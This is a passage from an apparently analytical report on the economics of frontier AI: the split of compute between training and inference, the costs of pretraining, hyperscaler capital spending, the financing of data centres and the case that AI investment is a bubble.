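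Even if final training runs are a small share of a leading developer's spending, the rest is necessary because the developer has to find out which methods work before it can risk months of a large cluster's time on one model. Investors who want a frontier model must therefore pay for the experiments too, although later models can also benefit from them.

### The balance between training and inference

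Inference also competes with training for chips. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI assumed that 80% of compute would go to training, but in 2025 it found that inference took 60 to 80%. That is much higher than the share in OpenAI's accounts for 2024, where inference made up only about a quarter of spending. Much of the difference may come from how inference is defined, because developers also run models to create synthetic data and to let a model practise on problems during training, and this work can count as either research or inference.

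OpenAI seems to be shifting its compute spending from research towards serving customers. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies that the 2025 budget was about $17 billion. Projections for 2025 put research compute at about $9 billion. If both figures are right, research fell from about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025.

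The share of chips available for training determines how much hardware a developer needs in total. If 80% are available, a developer with a $200 billion training cluster needs $250 billion of chips. If only 20 to 40% are available, it needs $500 billion to $1 trillion. The larger sum may not be harder to finance, though, because chips that serve customers bring in revenue as soon as they start running.

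### Why the largest pretraining runs stopped growing

Developers first pretrain a model by teaching it to predict a huge body of text. They then refine its behaviour in post-training, for example by having it practise on problems and rewarding correct answers. Until 2024, pretraining typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training.

From September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, changed that balance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could produce an equally good model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.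 The estimated saving depends on the test used to measure performance and excludes the cost of the experiments needed to develop the methods.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, computing power for experiments and specialised training data. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and a smaller model could reach customers sooner. It would also be cheaper to run, although Epoch AI was unsure how much this influenced OpenAI's choice of a smaller model.

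Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further large increase would noticeably raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but said that shortages of good text or suitable practice problems might hold training back for longer.

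OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, but public data do not yet confirm the prediction, because Grok 4's training run was still the largest known. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so there may have been larger runs that are not publicly known.

Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. Developers can keep increasing their compute budgets even while the largest pretraining runs stay the same size, because experiments, post-training and customers all use more compute.

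### Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion model

Dario Amodei forecast that a model would cost $10 billion by 2025, which was far too high for a single training run. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, a twentieth as much, and Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure in 2025 was $7.3 billion. A training run would reach $10 billion in late 2028 if costs grow 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, or in late 2027 if they grow 3.5-fold a year.

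The forecast was much closer as an estimate of a cluster's cost. By March 2025, xAI had equipped its Colossus cluster for about $7 billion. OpenAI's projected $9 billion of research computing for 2025 is also close to the forecast, but that sum covers work on many models.

### What the planned budgets would buy in 2030

Spread over four years, the price of a $200 billion cluster is $50 billion a year, before electricity and the owner's profit. OpenAI is already spending about that much on compute in 2026, though across many sites and uses. If its projections hold, it could afford to rent such a cluster by 2030.

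If OpenAI's compute and infrastructure spending grows at a steady rate from $50 billion in 2026 and totals $856 billion over the five years to 2030, it will reach about $365 billion in 2030. A single model costing $200 billion would take 55% of that year's budget. If final training runs took 7% of the total, as they did in 2024, OpenAI would spend about $26 billion on all of them. If serving customers took 60 to 80%, the remaining $73 billion to $146 billion would not be enough to pay for the $200 billion model.

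A $49 billion model, the cost implied by 2.5-fold growth from Grok 4, would take 13% of OpenAI's budget for 2030. That is nearly twice the 2024 share, but possible if OpenAI concentrated on one main model. Anthropic's signed computing contracts average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. The same model would take about 40% of that annual amount, and a $200 billion model would exceed it.

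## Data-centre investment and the investors who finance it

In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a data centre called Stargate, which would cost about $100 billion and open in 2028. That report was the best evidence at the time that anyone might pay for a cluster on the scale Epoch AI described, although Stargate would cost only half as much as Epoch AI's $200 billion cluster. OpenAI has since made larger plans with other partners, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together now spend more than $200 billion a quarter on long-lived assets. The money for such a cluster clearly exists, but it is less certain how long investors will keep supplying it, because the spending is outgrowing the cash that these companies' businesses bring in.

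### What became of Stargate

Stargate grew from one data centre into a programme of many. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced it at the White House in January 2025 with a budget of $500 billion. Eighteen months later, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported that the programme faced serious risks and that its organisers still had to prove they could build at that scale.

Texas has $89.5 billion of data-centre construction under way, led by the Stargate campus at Abilene, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that construction of Stargate Frontier, also in Texas, is well advanced and that its power supplier received a permit in November for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines.

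The New Mexico site is the closest match to the original plan. It will cost $165 billion, according to *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028. On that schedule, OpenAI would get a data centre in the year originally planned, and it would be more expensive than the one reported in 2024. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would still take about 18 months there, and the longest run worth doing is roughly nine months. Protests and lawsuits may also delay construction.

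OpenAI has leased a campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) gives its capacity as 8 gigawatts, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives it as 10 gigawatts. A typical AI data centre cost $38 billion per gigawatt in 2026. At that price, the whole campus would cost $300 billion to $380 billion, and the first phase of 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $160 billion.

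### How much the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's combined capital expenditure was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Since January, the four companies have also raised their spending plans for the year.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
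|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $175 to $185 billion | $195 to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $45 billion | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115 to $135 billion | $135 to $145 billion |
| Total | Over $210 billion | Over $640 billion | $720 to $740 billion |

Microsoft's figure for the quarter is the total minus the other three companies' figures. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion between July and October, but blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weak demand. Not all of the money goes to AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, includes robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud division accounted for about 65% of the company's third-quarter total.

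Amazon and Google both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Analysts' consensus forecast for the four companies' capital spending that year is $1.04 trillion, about 42% above their plans for 2026, according to a research note from the investment bank Jefferies summarised in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts higher totals of $957 billion for 2026 and over $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It counts nine companies, the big four plus Oracle and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The extra five would spend about $230 billion in 2026, which explains that year's difference. They would have to double their spending to explain the difference in 2027, so TrendForce is probably also more optimistic than the consensus about the big four.

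Some of this growth may come from higher prices for servers and components, so computing power could grow much more slowly than spending. The size of this effect is uncertain. If TrendForce's forecast of 60% growth in 2027 is right and prices rise by 10%, the companies will get 45% more equipment. If prices rise by 20%, they will get only 33% more.

Spending may also level off soon. Morgan Stanley expects eight large companies to spend $1.641 trillion in 2027 and $1.760 trillion in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026). Spending would then grow only 7% in 2028. The bank also warned that new requirements for developers could push some construction into 2029.

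### What capex implies about one training run

Annual capex is far larger than the cost of a model, as Google's budget shows. Google plans to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026. In the third quarter, it spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. At that ratio, it will buy roughly $130 billion of servers and networking equipment this year. If it uses 80% of this hardware for training, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, the training hardware is worth $104 billion. At 20%, the low end of Epoch AI's later findings, it is worth $26 billion.

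The hardware outlasts a single training run, so only part of its price counts towards the cost of that run. Google expects its servers to last six years, so a three-month run would use up one twenty-fourth of their value. The amortised cost would be $4.3 billion for a run on all $104 billion of hardware, and $1.1 billion for a run on $26 billion.

A company can, however, build up a cluster over several years. At its 2026 rate of spending, Google would take about two years to buy $200 billion of training hardware if 80% of that spending went to training, and almost eight years if only 20% did. In the slower case, the first servers would wear out before it finished. Google would also have to link the hardware, which it spreads over many sites and partly rents to customers.

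### Who supplies the money

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres mostly with cash from their own businesses, so their shareholders bore the cost through smaller dividends and buybacks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, now also sells new shares. It raised $84.75 billion in June 2026 in one of the largest share sales in history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026), and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway put in $10 billion through a private sale. In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of bonds and bought back no stock, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026).

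Many other investors lend to individual data-centre projects. These deals totalled at least $175 billion in the United States in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025). A JPMorgan banker told Fortune that the sums had become too large for any single part of the credit market.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how such lending lets Anthropic use more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips without buying them. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, covers much of any remaining loss.

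The lenders accepted different risks for different returns. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such backing and pays 8.5%, partly because its lenders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres to house Anthropic's computers, and Google covers part of the risk. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the project in November 2025, so lenders were relying heavily on its growth.

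Leases also let hyperscalers spread out their costs. Meta will pay only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent from 2028 and 2029. Other investors supply the remaining $33 billion or so. Alphabet has committed $152 billion to leases that have not yet begun and similar obligations, and $924 billion to future purchases. Together these commitments exceed its total assets of $1.0 trillion at the end of September, and some run beyond 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

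Chip suppliers also take on some of the risk. Nvidia has guaranteed part of the financing for the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio campus and invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which gives it a stake in a project likely to buy its chips.

### The strain on cash and credit

By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion and Alphabet's was $19.7 billion, so Microsoft and Meta together had about $85 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in during the third quarter.

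In June, Epoch AI had projected that capex at the four companies and Oracle would match their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. From 2023 to early 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow only 23%. On those trends, Alphabet's free cash flow would have reached zero in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2027, but both companies had a negative quarter sooner.

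Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, partly for temporary reasons. Unpaid customer bills, tax payments, a growing stock of AI chips for sale and similar changes absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. The shortfall may still grow, because Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan.

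All five companies remain profitable, but their profits so far reflect only part of what they are spending. A company pays for a server upfront but deducts the price from profit over the server's life, as depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, less than a sixth of what it spent on new equipment and buildings. If it bought $130 billion of servers and networking equipment every year, depreciation on those alone would eventually reach $130 billion a year, four times its current annual rate for all property and equipment. Alphabet's revenue would have to grow quickly to keep profits from falling.

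Investors have become more cautious. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading after its third-quarter results (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*), and Amazon's fell 7%. Jefferies reported on 5 November that credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay over safe government debt, had widened markedly. The cost of insuring against default had risen too, and investors seemed less willing to finance AI projects. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thought the spending race might peak in 2026, or at least pause.

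### The argument that AI investment is a bubble

In an influential estimate in June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calculated that the AI industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year. He started with Nvidia's expected annual sales of $150 billion and doubled them to cover buildings, energy and other costs. He then doubled the result to give the businesses that use the chips a 50% profit margin. He assumed the industry would earn about $100 billion, which left a gap of $500 billion.

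TrendForce's capex total for 2026 can replace Cahn's estimate of data-centre costs to bring the calculation up to date:

| | Cahn, 2024 | Updated to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on data centres | $300 billion | $957 billion |
| Revenue needed at a 50% margin | $600 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| AI revenue | $100 billion | $105 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic only) |
| Gap | $500 billion | $1.8 trillion |

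The updated gap is overstated in some ways. It leaves out AI revenue at every other company, including what Google and Meta earn from better advertising, and it includes some capex unrelated to AI. It also compares the cost of equipment that lasts for years with a single year's revenue. To repay $957 billion over six years with a 10% return, at the same margin, the industry would need about $440 billion of revenue a year. OpenAI and Anthropic would reach that in about a year if their combined revenue quadrupled again, as it did in 2025.

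But companies plan to spend at least as much in later years, and they will need additional revenue to cover each year's purchases. After six years of spending $957 billion a year, the industry would need $2.6 trillion in annual revenue. Spreading the cost over the life of the hardware therefore gives the industry more time to grow, but does not close the gap. The consultancy Bain estimated in 2025 that AI would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* (2025).

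That article also cites a study of 51 innovations of the 19th and 20th centuries, 37 of which led to bubbles. It compares AI with the dot-com boom, when telecom companies lent customers money to buy their equipment. Suppliers that finance their customers can make demand look stronger than it is. Amazon also has financial ties to a customer, Anthropic, which is a major user of its data centres. Amazon (2026) reported second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. A setback at Anthropic would therefore hurt both Amazon's investments and its sales.

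Hyperscalers reply that demand for computing already exceeds what they can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers take up new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud division rose 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter. This growth is much stronger evidence of demand than executives' forecasts, but some of it comes from AI developers that pay their bills with investors' money.

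Owners can also use training chips for inference if larger training runs stop being worthwhile. This protects them if one model disappoints but customers keep using others. It would help much less if overall demand for AI fell, or if the cost of running models fell faster than usage grew. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, so usage would have to grow about tenfold to keep the same chips in use.

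A crash could even make a large training run cheaper, since surviving developers could buy or rent chips from failed ones. After the dot-com crash, new businesses benefited from the networks that earlier investors had paid for. But AI chips lose their value much sooner than cables, so developers would have only a few years to benefit from the used chips.

### What would make lenders or shareholders stop

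Epoch AI named a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons for AI growth to slow before 2030. Higher interest rates alone would probably not slow it. Repaying $200 billion over five years costs about $47 billion a year at 5.75%, the rate on most of Anthropic's chip debt, and $51 billion at 8.5%, so a developer that could afford the payments at the lower rate could probably afford them at the higher one.

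Lenders would be more likely to stop lending if they doubted they would be repaid at all. A large developer might miss its lease payments, or the chips used as collateral might lose so much resale value that they no longer covered the loans. These risks are connected, because a developer's failure would put many used chips on the market when demand was already weak.

Lenders also depend on guarantees that may be hard to repeat at a larger scale. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit computing growth in the near term, partly because Broadcom and its partners hope to extend the Anthropic arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would back about $600 billion of it. Lenders might not believe that Broadcom could pay that much if several AI developers failed together.

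Developers may also run out of investors large enough to support them. Heninger (2025) calculated in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* that if the capital received by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept growing at its recent pace, it would total about $23 trillion by July 2030. All the world's sovereign wealth funds together held $14.3 trillion in 2025. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, slightly more than the $127 billion implied by the trend of 3.5-fold growth a year. The trend cannot last until 2030 without enormous new wealth, so developers will have to fund more of their growth from revenue or grow more slowly.

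Shareholders have less direct control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell but cannot overrule him. A lower share price still makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing stock. Meta's shares fell 5% to 7% in June after a report that it was considering a share sale. Hyperscalers could respond by cutting new orders, but long-term contracts would still commit them to some spending.

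Investors could still fund a $200 billion cluster if data-centre investment slowed considerably. It would cost about a fifth of what analysts expect the four hyperscalers to spend in 2027, and its owner could spread the purchase over several years. A three-month training run with an amortised cost of $200 billion is far less plausible, because it would need a $3.2 trillion cluster, equal to three years of the four companies' combined spending at the 2027 rate.
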